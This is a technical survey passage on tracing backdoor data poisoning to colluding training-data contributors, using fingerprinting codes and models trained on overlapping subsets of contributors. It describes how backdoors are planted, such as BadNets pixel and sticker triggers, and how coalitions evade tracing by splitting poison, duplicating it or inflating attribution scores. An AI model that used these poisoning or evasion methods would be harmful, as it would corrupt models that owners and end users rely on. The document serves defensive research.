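# Tracing coordinated data poisoning and backdoors to colluding training-data contributors

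## Backdoors planted by several contributors, and the problem of tracing them

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The best-known form plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor. When a model is trained on data from many contributors, several of them can plant a backdoor together, each supplying a share of the poisoned data small enough to go unnoticed.

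Tracing means working back from a model's misbehaviour to the people behind it. Distributors of films and software have long faced a similar problem, and mathematicians have developed fingerprinting codes to address it. These codes mark each customer's copy so that a pirated copy identifies at least one of the customers who made it, even if several blended their copies. Mathematicians have proved that the codes work, but a trained model is much messier than a film, and it is far from clear that the proofs carry over.

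### From many contributors to one model

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training runs labelled examples through the function, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Each example has its own gradient, which determines how that example would change the parameters, and the training algorithm averages these gradients over each batch. By the end, every contributor's data has influenced the same parameters, so nobody can identify one contributor's part by inspecting the model.

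Contributors do not always hand over their data. *Robust and Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hospital that has seen too few lung cancer patients to train a good detector alone, so it joins with other hospitals, all of which must keep their scans in-house. Federated learning suits such cases. A server sends the current model to the participants, called clients. Each client trains the model on local data and returns only the change in parameters, and the server combines these changes before starting the next round. Other systems use cryptography to hide the data. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) studies one in which a group of servers jointly computes the model while the data owners' records stay private. In community training, the subject of *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (2026), a model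 owner who lacks computing power picks one outside trainer at each step, and the honest trainers' updates dilute any backdoor a malicious trainer inserts.

The word "contributor" covers all of these suppliers of data or updates. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) distinguishes the data provider from the model owner, who trains and deploys the model and is the attack's first victim, and from the end user. Accounts of backdoor attacks often conflate the owner and the end user. The attacker may later submit the triggering input themselves, but an innocent user may also trigger the backdoor during normal use, so the person who entered the input is not automatically a suspect.

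### A patch and a false label

Some poisoners want to ruin the model, and its owner will notice when accuracy collapses, but a backdoor attacker wants accuracy to stay high. Guo and colleagues also distinguish data poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with training examples, from model poisoning, in which a participant directly alters the update sent to the server. Model poisoning gives the attacker more freedom but is possible only where contributors send updates.

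In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the classic demonstration of a backdoor. They started with a network that read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images, with 99.5% accuracy. They copied randomly chosen training images, added a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels to the bottom right corner of each copy, changed its label to a wrong digit, and added the copies to the training set. That corner is always dark in the original images, so the trigger never occurs by accident. The retrained network learned the ordinary task from the clean images, and from the altered ones it learned to associate the bright corner with the false label.

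They tried the single-pixel version on all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases it fell slightly. On images with the trigger, the network gave the attacker's chosen digit at least 99.91% of the time. The attack still succeeded when doctored images made up only 10% of the training set, and Rose and colleagues cite later stealthy attacks that control under 1% of the data.

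A second experiment used photographs of American traffic signs. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. With each trigger, the network classified more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

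*BadNets* provides limited evidence about data contributors because its attacker controls training. The attacker is either a contractor whom the victim pays to train the model or the publisher of a ready-made one. The contractor must keep to the victim's network design and return a model that meets the victim's accuracy target, but may otherwise change the training procedure freely, or even set the parameters by hand. In some of the digit runs, Gu and colleagues had to adjust the step size and batch size before training would converge. A data contributor could not make these changes, because they control only the examples they supply.

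### Lone attackers, coalitions and duplicate accounts

Rose and colleagues note that a coalition of attackers can divide the poison among its members' datasets so that each looks less suspicious. Collusion can also defeat a natural way to test a suspect, which is to remove that person's data from the model and see whether the misbehaviour stops. If two members supply duplicate poison, removing either one's data leaves the backdoor in place, so neither appears responsible. Rose and colleagues show that in an idealised setting even perfect removal fails in this way.

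In *On Provable Backdoor Defense in Collaborative Learning*, Qiao, Bai and colleagues (2021) measure the size of a coalition by counting only attackers who cooperate on the same trigger. If every contributor is malicious but each works alone with a different trigger, every coalition has size one, which is the easy case for their method. Two contributors who share a trigger form a coalition of two, which requires a stronger defence.

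One person may also open several accounts. Fingerprinting handles this through its definition of a user. In *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2011), a "user" is one marked copy, so a person who holds five copies counts as five users. The same convention works for training data, but the coalition size c then counts accounts rather than people, and a guarantee against coalitions of up to three does not cover a single person with four accounts.

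Researchers in machine-learning security also use "collusion" in a different sense. *SoK*, a survey of colluding adversaries (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), counts a poisoner who helps a different attacker at test time as colluding. For instance, the poisoner might make the model memorise more so that the second attacker can work out whose records it contains.

### What counts as solving the problem

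In the procedure Rose and colleagues describe, a client first reports a misclassification. The tracing service receives this report and a record of the training process, which might include saved intermediate versions of the model. It then ranks all data owners by a responsibility score and lists those it accuses, usually everyone whose score passes a threshold.

To say how good such a list is, write C for the true coalition, which has c members among n contributors, and A for the set of people accused. Two things can go wrong, and Laarhoven and de Weger bound each by a separate probability:

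- someone innocent is on the list (A is not contained in C), with probability at most ε₁;
- nobody guilty is on the list (A and C have no member in common), with probability at most ε₂.

They call the first guarantee soundness and the second completeness. Both must hold for any strategy the coalition adopts, provided it stays within the stated size and follows the rules of the model. This is much stronger than a low error rate in an experiment, which covers only the attacks the experimenters tried.

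ε₁ refers to the whole group. Many experimental papers instead report a rate per innocent person, which can be much lower. A tracer that wrongly accuses each innocent contributor with probability 0.1% will accuse about ten innocent people on average among 10,000 contributors. A rate of one in a million per person would be enough to keep the chance of any false accusation below 1%. Rose and colleagues judge their system by the share of guilty owners it catches at low false accusation rates, because a false accusation can have legal consequences for an innocent owner.

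The list of accused contributors must also be allowed to be empty. *Universal Fingerprinting* (Moulin, 2008) gives two reasons. The suspicious object may be unrelated to the fingerprints, in which case any accusation is false, and reliable detection becomes impossible when there are too many colluders. The first reason is especially important for trained models, because they make many mistakes even when no one has tampered with their training data.

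Completeness requires identifying only one colluder. Catching the entire coalition is a different and seemingly much harder goal, and *Blind Fingerprinting* (2008) defines a separate error probability for it, the probability that at least one colluder is missing from the list. A method that catches no colluders fails at both goals, but one that catches only some still achieves the first. In general, no method can guarantee catching everyone, because, as *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) points out, colluders can always release one member's copy unedited, and that copy contains no trace of the others. *Asymptotics of Fingerprinting and Group Testing* (2014) offers hope of catching everyone only when the colluders play symmetric roles.

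A colluder whose poisoned examples made no difference to the finished model may be as guilty as the rest, but the model's behaviour provides no evidence against them. Whether the owner aims to find one colluder or all of them also matters in practice. If the owner identifies only one, discards that contributor's data and retrains, the backdoor may remain because the others' poisoned examples are still in the training set.

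Finding the poisoned examples is a separate task from identifying who is responsible for them. Poison Forensics, an earlier method that Rose and colleagues describe, searches for the individual training examples behind a misclassification. Even with a complete record of who supplied each example, investigators must decide how to combine the scores for examples into a score for each contributor. A large honest contributor may hold many examples that each score a little, while a poisoner may hide a handful of bad examples among thousands of good ones. Where the training data is confidential, publishing a score for each example could also reveal whether a particular example was in the training set. The contribution record also names only the account that supplied the data, which someone else may have controlled. A hospital whose computers an intruder controls can unknowingly supply poisoned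 scans, and no analysis of the model can distinguish it from a hospital that did so on purpose.

### Where a fingerprint can enter

In the original setting, the distributor puts a fingerprint in the copy it hands out and later reads what is left of it. With poisoned data, the contributor supplies the material, and nobody has marked it. There are three ways around this problem, and they do not all catch the same people.

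The most direct approach is to keep to the original setting and mark copies of the model. *BlackCATT* (Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues, 2026) proposes a federated system in which the server gives every data owner a slightly different copy, which answers a shared set of secret test inputs with a pattern of labels particular to that owner. If a stolen model turns up online, an investigator submits the test inputs and compares the answers with each owner's pattern. (The marks are themselves a kind of backdoor, planted by the defender.) Owners who pool their copies can blur the pattern, and the proofs behind the codes rest on the marking assumption, that on each test input the merged model must give a label that at least one of their copies gives. This method traces people who leak copies, and *BlackCATT* explicitly assumes that the data owners do not poison the training, so its success is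 no evidence that anyone can trace a backdoor. The same caution applies to the classical codes for films and software.

Another method puts the fingerprint into the training plan. Qiao and colleagues train several models, each on a different subset of contributors, and record whose data went into which model in a table of zeros and ones (an inclusion matrix). Each contributor's column serves as their codeword, which the model owner chooses, not the contributor. Suppose there are three models, and Ann's data goes into models 1 and 2, Ben's into 1 and 3, and Cem's into 2 and 3. If a triggered input fools models 1 and 3 but not model 2, and only one contributor is an attacker, that attacker is Ben. If it fools all three models, at least two contributors are involved, but the table doesn't show which ones.

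Qiao and colleagues treat detecting an attack, recovering the correct label and tracking the attackers as separate aims, each with its own requirements for the table. Tracking requires that no two possible coalitions up to the permitted size produce the same pattern. Evidence from this approach concerns poisoners, as do the group tests on federated clients, which rest on similar reasoning. Its weak point is the assumption that one member's data is enough to plant the backdoor in any model trained on it. A coalition could make that false by splitting its poison into small enough shares.

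The remaining approach uses the trained model's output as evidence of whose data produced it, without marks or a special training plan. The data itself serves as the codeword. Training data attribution methods do this example by example. As *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) defines them, they take an input, the training set and the trained model, and return a score for each training example that measures its contribution to the model's prediction on that input. Some of these methods are designed to find poisoners, including the scores of Rose and colleagues, which compare the gradient of the misclassified input with those of each owner's examples, and the tests that remove one owner's data.

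Other theorems establish when an accurate output must reveal whose data went into it. They concern contributors in general, not poisoners or leakers specifically, so a person identified this way may be honest. To accuse someone of planting a backdoor, an investigator has to link that person's data to the triggered behaviour in particular. Contributors can also influence this kind of evidence, because they choose the data they submit. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) describes how a single federated client can inflate its own measured contribution without harming the model's accuracy, and warns that manipulated scores could lead a system to misidentify the harmful participants.

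## Fingerprinting codes: how colluders are traced from a copied file

If a film distributor hides a different string of bits in every copy it sells, two customers can compare their copies and see that the places where the copies differ must contain marks. They can then combine scenes from both copies and release a film whose string matches neither of theirs. Boneh and Shaw described this problem for software, documents and images in *Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting for Digital Data*, and designed strings that still let the distributor identify one of the colluders.

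### Codewords and the marking assumption

The string hidden in a user's copy is that user's codeword. It has m symbols, and the distributor puts each one in a different part of the content, such as a separate scene. The symbols here are 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues write in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* that a typical system can reliably read about seven bits per minute of video. A two-hour film therefore has room for only about 840 bits, so researchers compare codes mainly by the length they need.

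A position is detectable to a coalition if its members hold different symbols there. The marking assumption is that the coalition can change only detectable positions, so the released copy keeps the members' shared symbol everywhere else. The words a coalition can produce under this rule make up its feasible set.

Jiang, Wen and Cheng (2025), in *On Anti-collusion Codes for Averaging Attack in Multimedia Fingerprinting*, give a small example with five users:

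| User | Codeword |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0110 |
| 2 | 0100 |
| 3 | 0011 |
| 4 | 1001 |
| 5 | 0000 |

Suppose users 1, 2 and 3 collude. Their codewords all have 0 in the first position and differ in the other three, so their feasible set contains the eight words that begin with 0. One of these, 0000, is the codeword of user 5, who is innocent. The colluders can therefore release an exact copy of user 5's codeword without ever having seen it. They cannot produce user 4's codeword, because it begins with 1. A useful code must make it very unlikely that colluders produce an innocent user's codeword.

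There are two reasons to believe the marking assumption. In Boneh and Shaw's model, the colluders find marks by comparing their copies, so where the copies agree they can't tell a mark from the rest of the file. For watermarked video, Furon and Pérez-Freire (2009) argue in *Worst case attacks against binary probabilistic traitor tracing codes* that colluders who lack the secret watermarking key cannot make a scene that contains a symbol none of them received. They can see that two versions of a scene differ, but they may not know which is the 0 and which is the 1.

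In some models, colluders can also make a detectable mark unreadable. With only two symbols, this doesn't help them, because the distributor can treat the unreadable mark as either 0 or 1, and the colluders could have chosen either one themselves.

### Why binary codes cannot be free of error

Boneh and Shaw gave a short proof that no binary code can trace colluders with certainty, even if there are only three users and the distributor knows that exactly two of them colluded.

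Whatever codewords the three users have, at each position at least two of the users hold the same symbol. The majority word is made up of these shared symbols. If users 1 and 2 collude, the marking assumption forces them to keep the symbol wherever theirs agree, and that symbol is also the one in the majority word. Where their symbols differ, they can write any symbol, including the one in the majority word. The majority word is therefore in their feasible set. The same argument applies to users 1 and 3, and to users 2 and 3.

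A distributor who finds the majority word cannot tell which of the three pairs produced it. Any user the distributor accuses could be innocent, because the other two could have produced the word together. If the three pairs are equally likely, accusing any one user is wrong a third of the time, and accusing nobody lets the guilty pair go free. Longer codewords don't help, because the argument applies to each position separately. Adding users doesn't help either, because the same problem arises with any three of them.

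The error can still be made small. To release the majority word, users 1 and 2 have to know it, and wherever their own symbols differ, it depends on user 3's codeword. They can look up that codeword if the code is fixed and public, but they can only guess if the distributor drew the code at random and kept it secret. With 50 differing positions, random guesses would produce the majority word about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Binary codes therefore rely on secret random choices and accept a small chance of error.

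The proof also depends on having only two symbols. With a larger alphabet, three users can hold three different symbols at one position, so there is no majority. If the colluders can release only symbols they hold, the symbol at that position identifies one of them with certainty. Škorić and colleagues cite a code of this kind that traces colluders without error, but it needs nearly as many symbols as the codeword has positions. Video systems typically support at most 16.

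### The staircase code

Boneh and Shaw's code is easiest to see with four users and blocks of three bits:

| User | Block A | Block B | Block C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 111 | 111 |
| 2 | 000 | 111 | 111 |
| 3 | 000 | 000 | 111 |
| 4 | 000 | 000 | 000 |

Before hiding the codewords, the distributor shuffles the nine positions, using the same secret order for everybody. When a pirated copy turns up, the distributor undoes the shuffle and counts the ones in each block.

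User 2 is the only user whose symbols change between block A and block B. Suppose users 1, 3 and 4 collude without user 2. They find six positions where user 1 has a 1 and the other two have a 0, and three positions where users 1 and 3 have a 1 and user 4 has a 0. They can work out from the group of six that user 2 is missing, but they cannot tell which three of those positions belong to block A. However many ones they write in the six positions, the secret order distributes them randomly between the two blocks, so the blocks will tend to have similar counts of ones. A large difference between the counts for A and B is therefore evidence against user 2. Similarly, a large difference between B and C is evidence against user 3.

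The end blocks provide stronger evidence. Everyone except user 1 has 000 in block A, so a single 1 there proves that user 1 took part. Everyone except user 4 has 111 in block C, so a single 0 there proves that user 4 took part. If neither end block contains such proof, the count of 1s is zero in block A and three in block C, so it must jump somewhere between them. For example, users 2 and 3 differ only in block B. If they write 000 there, the counts are 0, 0 and 3, and the jump points to user 3. If they write 111, the counts are 0, 3 and 3, and the jump points to user 2.

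Three bits per block are far too few in practice. Suppose users 1 and 3 collude and write three ones in the six positions they can't separate. There is a 1 in 20 chance that all three land in block B. The counts are then 0, 3 and 3, so user 2 looks guilty and the colluders look innocent. With ten bits per block and ten ones, the chance falls to 1 in 184,756.

Colluders can make tracing harder by spreading the rise over many blocks, so that no single jump stands out. Peikert, shelat and Smith, in *Lower Bounds for Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting*, report that Boneh and Shaw's proof requires at least 2c² log(2c/ε) bits per block, where ε is the permitted chance of error and c + 1 is the number of users. For the four users above and an error of 1%, this is about 115 bits per block if the logarithm is natural. The total length grows as c³ log(1/ε). Peikert and colleagues showed that a gradual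 rise defeats any much shorter staircase code, so a better analysis could not make the code much shorter. When the number of users, n, is large, the staircase has to be combined with other codes, which brings the length to the order of c⁴ log n log(1/ε). Peikert and colleagues thought file-sharing networks could produce coalitions of 100 or more, for which c⁴ is at least 100 million.

### Tardos's random code

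Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, reduced the code length to the order of c² log(n/ε), roughly the square root of what the earlier codes needed. He dropped the blocks and made every position random.

It helps to think of each position as a way of splitting the users into two groups. Škorić and Michiels (2020), in *The Blob*, describe how a pay-television operator might do this. Most of the time every customer receives the same stream, but now and then the operator sends a short piece in two versions, with version 0 going to some customers and version 1 to the rest. Each such piece gives a little information about who is behind a pirated stream. Tardos's code is a way of choosing the groups and adding up the evidence:

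1. For each position, the distributor draws a secret bias p between 0 and 1. Values near 0 and 1 are the most likely. The probability density is 1/(π√(p(1−p))), which the distributor can obtain by drawing an angle evenly between 0 and 90 degrees and squaring its sine. (The full construction leaves out the most extreme biases. Tardos excluded those within 1/(300c) of 0 or 1.)
2. At that position, each user independently receives a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise.
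3. When a pirated copy appears, the distributor compares it with every user's codeword and gives the user a score at each position.
4. The distributor adds up each user's scores and accuses everyone whose total is above a threshold Z.

The score is positive if the user's symbol matches the pirated copy and negative if it doesn't. Its size depends on how rare the user's symbol is:

| | Pirated copy has 1 | Pirated copy has 0 |
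|---|---|---|
| User has 1 | +√((1−p)/p) | −√((1−p)/p) |
| User has 0 | −√(p/(1−p)) | +√(p/(1−p)) |

If p is 0.1, for example, only about one user in ten has a 1. A user who shares a 1 with the pirated copy gains 3 points, while one who shares a 0 gains only a third of a point, because nearly everybody has a 0. Laarhoven and de Weger analyse this symmetric form of the score. Tardos counted only the positions where the pirated copy has a 1, which discarded half the evidence.

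The distributor varies the biases because tossing a fair coin at every position would let colluders keep their expected scores as low as those of innocent users. Suppose that p is always 1/2, so that every match earns 1 point and every mismatch loses 1 point, and that three colluders release the symbol only one of them holds whenever they disagree. They disagree at about three-quarters of the positions, and together lose 1 point at each. At the remaining quarter they all hold the same symbol, must release it, and together gain 3 points. Their expected total is zero, the same as for innocent users. Positions with extreme biases prevent this strategy from working. Where p is 0.1 and one of the three has a 1, releasing that 1 earns its owner 3 points and subtracts only a third of a point from each of the other two.

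### How long the code must be

The code length follows from comparing an innocent user's total with the colluders' totals. Where the pirated copy has a 1 at a position with bias p, an innocent user gains √((1−p)/p) with probability p and loses √(p/(1−p)) with probability 1−p. The expected gain and expected loss are both √(p(1−p)), so the mean is 0, and the variance is (1−p) + p = 1. The calculation for a 0 is the same with the symbols swapped. Over m positions, an innocent user's total therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation √m.

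For the colluders, take a position where k of the c members have a 1. If they release a 1, their scores add up to (k − cp)/√(p(1−p)). If they release a 0, the sum has the opposite sign. Now let G(p) be the probability that they release a 1 at a position with bias p, minus the probability that they release a 0. Since k follows a binomial distribution, differentiating the binomial probabilities shows that the coalition's expected sum at that position is √(p(1−p)) · G′(p). Averaging over the biases means multiplying by the density and integrating, and the square roots cancel:

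∫₀¹ √(p(1−p)) · G′(p) · 1/(π√(p(1−p))) dp = (G(1) − G(0))/π = 2/π

The last step uses the marking assumption. As p approaches 1, all the colluders have a 1 and must release it, so G(1) is 1. As p approaches 0, they all have a 0 and must release that, so G(0) is −1. The colluders' strategy determines the values of G in between, but only the end points affect their combined total. After m positions, that total is about 2m/π, whether they take a majority vote, toss coins or always write a 1 when they can.

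The average colluder therefore has a total of 2m/(πc), and at least one colluder must be at or above the average. To catch that person, the distributor can set the threshold no higher than this. It must also be high enough to protect the innocent. If the totals are close to normally distributed, an innocent user passes the threshold with probability at most exp(−Z²/2m). Write ε₁, as before, for the permitted chance of accusing anyone innocent. With n users, it is enough that n · exp(−Z²/2m) equals ε₁, which gives Z = √(2m ln(n/ε₁)). Setting this equal to 2m/(πc) and solving for m gives

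m ≈ (π²/2) c² ln(n/ε₁) ≈ 4.93 c² ln(n/ε₁).

The code length grows as c² because the evidence against each colluder builds up by about 1/c per position, while random fluctuations grow as √m. The number of users matters much less, since the length grows only with its logarithm. If ε₁ is 1%, going from a thousand users to a million makes the code about 60% longer.

This is an estimate for large coalitions. It treats the totals as normally distributed and the coalition's total as equal to its mean, and both approximations improve as c grows. Laarhoven and de Weger proved the constant π²/2 without assuming normality, but only in the limit of large c, and their correction shrinks slowly, in proportion to c^(−1/3). They also proved that a constant of 23.79, compared with Tardos's original 100, is enough for every coalition of two or more.

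Part of the improvement came from tighter proofs, and part from the symmetric score. Counting the zeros doubles the coalition's total, which cuts the code length by a factor of four for large coalitions. Tardos had tied the two kinds of error together, so that missing every colluder was far less likely than accusing an innocent user. A distributor can often accept a higher risk of missing them all, because a group that escapes once may leave more evidence in the next film. Škorić and colleagues also shortened the code by allowing more misses, which lowered the constant for Tardos's own score to about 45.

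With 1,000 users and a 1% chance of any false accusation, the three constants give these lengths:

| Coalition size | Large-coalition estimate (4.93) | Proven for every c ≥ 2 (23.79) | Tardos's original (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 227 | 1,096 | 4,605 |
| 5 | 1,420 | 6,847 | 28,782 |
| 10 | 5,681 | 27,389 | 115,129 |

The 840 bits in a two-hour film are too few for the proven guarantee against even two colluders. If tracing a backdoor required a separately trained model for each position in the code, as in the scheme of Qiao and colleagues, that guarantee would require more than a thousand models.

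### Why much shorter codes are impossible

Tardos also proved that, for reasonable error rates, every code needs a length of at least the order of c² ln(n/ε₁), so later researchers could improve only the constant. Peikert and colleagues proved a similar bound under narrower conditions, and their proof shows how colluders can hide.

In their attack, the colluders count how many of them have a 1 at a position and release a 1 with a probability that depends on the count. With 20 colluders, the probability is 0.5% if one of them has a 1, 2% if two do, and 50% if ten do. If more than ten have a 1, the same probabilities apply to releasing a 0, based on how many have a 0. Replacing one colluder changes the count by at most one, so the probability changes only slightly. Among 21 users, there are 21 possible coalitions of 20, each leaving out a different user. If the code is too short, all these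 coalitions produce the same words with similar probabilities. No user belongs to all of them, so the distributor is in the same position as with the majority word.

The best possible constant is below π²/2. Laarhoven and de Weger give it as 2 ln 2, or about 1.4, for large coalitions. That figure seems to assume a base-two logarithm, and it would be 2 with the natural logarithm used here. Either way, Tardos's code with the symmetric score is a few times longer than the theoretical minimum. *On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games* (2010) derives such limits by treating fingerprinting as a game in which the distributor chooses the biases and the colluders choose their strategy. As coalitions grow, the distributor's best choice approaches the distribution that Tardos proposed.

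Scoring groups of users together instead of one at a time can get closer to the minimum. *Asymptotics of Fingerprinting and Group Testing* calls group scoring joint decoding and individual scoring simple decoding, and describes joint decoding as optimal but slow. Just 1,000 users can form about 8 trillion different groups of five. Meerwald and Furon (2011), in *Towards joint decoding of binary Tardos fingerprinting codes*, made joint decoding practical by first scoring users individually, discarding those who look innocent, and examining groups only among the remaining suspects. Once the evidence against one colluder is strong enough, their program uses that person's codeword to help find the others.

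Another method still scores users individually but accounts for how the colluders made their copy. If the distributor knew their strategy, the best score for an individual user would be a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the pirated copy with and without that user's involvement. But the distributor doesn't know the strategy and may estimate it badly. Tardos's score separates the guilty from the innocent less sharply than that ratio would, but its mean and variance depend only on the size of the coalition.

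In experiments, many researchers test codes against majority or minority votes. Furon and Pérez-Freire calculated the worst attacks for several kinds of colluder and found that these votes are far from the worst, so a code that does well in these tests may do much worse against a better strategy.

### Conditions for the guarantee

Besides the marking assumption, the argument above relies on three conditions:

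- the colluders do not know the biases;
- an innocent user's codeword is independent of the pirated copy, once the biases are fixed;
- the coalition has no more members than the distributor planned for.

They protect against different errors, so it matters which one fails.

If the biases leak, the colluders can write a 0 where p is below 1/2 and a 1 where p is above 1/2, whenever the rules allow it. Repeating the integral with this strategy shows that their expected total falls by a factor of 2^(c−1). For five colluders it falls to a sixteenth, so the code would have to be 256 times as long to catch them with the same score. Innocent users are still safe because their symbols remain independent of the copy. Furon and Pérez-Freire showed that tracing is still possible in theory, since the copy always contains some information about its makers, but it requires a much longer code or a better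 score.

Leaked codewords are more dangerous for innocent users. Colluders who know another user's codeword can copy its symbols at every position they can change, which raises that user's total and may lead to a false accusation. A dishonest distributor can frame a customer even more easily by releasing that customer's copy, and researchers developed asymmetric fingerprinting to prevent this. The independence condition is easy to meet when the distributor assigns random codewords, but much harder to meet when a contributor's own data serves as the codeword, because honest contributors may have taken material from the same sources as the colluders.

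A coalition larger than planned may escape detection, but it does not make innocent users more likely to be accused. If the coalition is twice as large as planned, its members' totals average only half the threshold, so they will probably not be accused. Innocent users' totals still have mean 0 and standard deviation √m. Škorić and colleagues therefore define their guarantee against false accusations for coalitions of any size, and limit c only in their guarantee of catching someone. For training data, this means that a person who opens extra accounts does not make a false accusation more likely.

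The planned number of colluders matters most when the distributor chooses the length of the code, which can't be changed once the copies are distributed. Meerwald and Furon's methods for analysing a pirated copy also assume a maximum number of colluders, but an investigator who finds nobody can repeat the analysis with a higher maximum.

### Averaged copies

Colluders who hold images, video or sound can also average all their copies instead of choosing one version of each scene. According to Jiang and colleagues, averaging is attractive because every colluder takes the same risk, each person's mark gets weaker as more people join, and the averaged copy can look more like the unmarked original than any of the copies that went into it.

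But averaging can also make tracing easier. A distributor who has the original can subtract it and read, at each position, what share of the colluders had a 1. In the five-user example, averaging the copies of users 1, 2 and 3 gives 0, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. If the distributor knows that there are at most three colluders, the value of 1/3 shows that there are exactly three. The 0 at the first position clears user 4, who has a 1 there. Among the remaining users, only user 3 has a 1 at the last position, so user 3 is guilty. Removing user 3's contribution leaves the average of the other two colluders' codewords, which is 0, 1, 1/2 and 0. Both of them must have a 1 at the second position, and only users 1 and 2 do.

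The distributor has now found all three colluders. If the colluders had mixed scenes instead, they could have released 0000 and pointed the distributor to user 5. Jiang and colleagues describe codes that can identify every colluder this way, as long as the number of colluders does not exceed a chosen maximum. The calculation assumes that the colluders gave every copy equal weight and that noise does not hide the fractions. It also assumes that the marks add up in a simple way, so it is a poor guide to averaging the weights of neural networks.

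### Errors, erasures and predictable data

Compression and editing damage real copies, and watermark readers are imperfect, so a symbol may be wrong or missing even where all the colluders had the same one. Codes that allow for these errors are called robust.

The earlier integral shows how much longer the code must be to tolerate reading errors. Suppose that, at positions where all the colluders agree, the distributor reads the wrong symbol with probability β. Then G(1) falls from 1 to 1−2β, and G(0) rises from −1 to −(1−2β). The coalition's total score is multiplied by 1−2β, so the code must be 1/(1−2β)² times as long. An error rate of 10% requires about 56% more positions. At 50%, these positions contain no information about what the colluders held, and no code is long enough for this score to work.

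Missing symbols do less damage than wrong ones. If a fraction f of these positions is unreadable, the distributor can guess each one by tossing a coin, and only about half the guesses will be wrong. The code must then be 1/(1−f)² times as long, the factor Škorić and Michiels give for erasures. Losing 10% of the symbols adds about 23% to the length, and losing half quadruples it. Both calculations hold only if the errors are independent of the innocent users' codewords.

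Tracing is harder when attackers can recognise the marks without comparing copies. Jiang, Yilmaz and Ayday (2022), in *Robust Fingerprint of Location Trajectories Under Differential Privacy*, studied this problem in datasets that record people's movements. If a dataset gives a walker's position every ten seconds, two neighbouring points are unlikely to be a kilometre apart. An attacker who knows how people normally move can spot a point that doesn't fit, conclude that it is probably a mark, and change it. This requires only one copy, even though the marking assumption says that a single copy has no detectable positions. In their experiments, the Boneh–Shaw and Tardos codes were both vulnerable to this attack. Their own method avoids it by using only marks that are plausible given the neighbouring points.

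## Training many models on coded subsets of contributors

To trace poisoners, a model owner can train many models, each on data from a different group of contributors, and use each model as one position in a fingerprinting code. The idea grew out of a defence that was not designed to trace anyone.

### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and gives every input the label that most models choose. A poisoned example sits in only one part, so it can change only one vote. Suppose 30 models vote for "stop sign" and 9 for the runner-up. Ten poisoned examples can at most change the count to 20 to 19, so the label stays the same whatever those examples contain. In general, the number of poisoned examples a label can withstand is about half the gap in votes between the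 top two labels.

The proof requires that poison in one part cannot affect another. Levine and Feizi therefore assign each image to a part by the sum of its pixel values, sort the images before training, and fix the random seeds. The guarantee also covers backdoors, but according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), only if the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data.

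With more parts, each model gets less data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of training examples an attacker can add or remove while at least half the test images provably keep their correct label.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Attack size withstood |
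|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

On the photographs and traffic signs, using more parts made both accuracy and protection worse because the individual models became too inaccurate to agree. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets better guarantees by using each example to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible if an unproven conjecture holds and the individual models learn from data as efficiently as possible.

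These guarantees limit the number of poisoned examples rather than the number of malicious contributors. One contributor with thousands of images could reach every part, so a defence against contributors has to keep each person's data together. If the owner splits the contributors into separate groups, trains a model on each group and takes a majority vote, defeating c attackers takes at least 2c + 1 groups. Two attackers therefore require at least five groups, and no model can use more than a fifth of the data. Separate groups also make tracing difficult, because everyone in a group has the same codeword and a successful attack on their model makes them all suspects.

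### Overlapping groups

Qiao and colleagues put each contributor's data into several models. One of their tables has six contributors and three models:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A lone attacker's data is always used to train exactly two of the three models, so a triggered image fools the majority. An owner who knows the table can recover the right label, because the model that disagrees with the other two must be the clean one. Each model learns from two-thirds of the data, compared with one-third if the groups did not overlap. But contributors 1 and 2 have identical columns, so the owner cannot tell from this table which of them is the attacker.

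The reasoning depends on two assumptions, independence and determinism. Independence means the backdoor appears in any model trained on at least one attacker's data, regardless of who the other contributors are. Determinism means all the backdoored models give the same false label. If the clean models are also accurate, the outputs contain only two labels, the true one and the attacker's.

To extend this to coalitions, write a 1 for every model that includes at least one member and a 0 for every other model. This gives each possible coalition a pattern, and the patterns determine what the table can do:

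- It detects an attack if no coalition's pattern consists entirely of 1s, since at least one clean model will then disagree with the rest.
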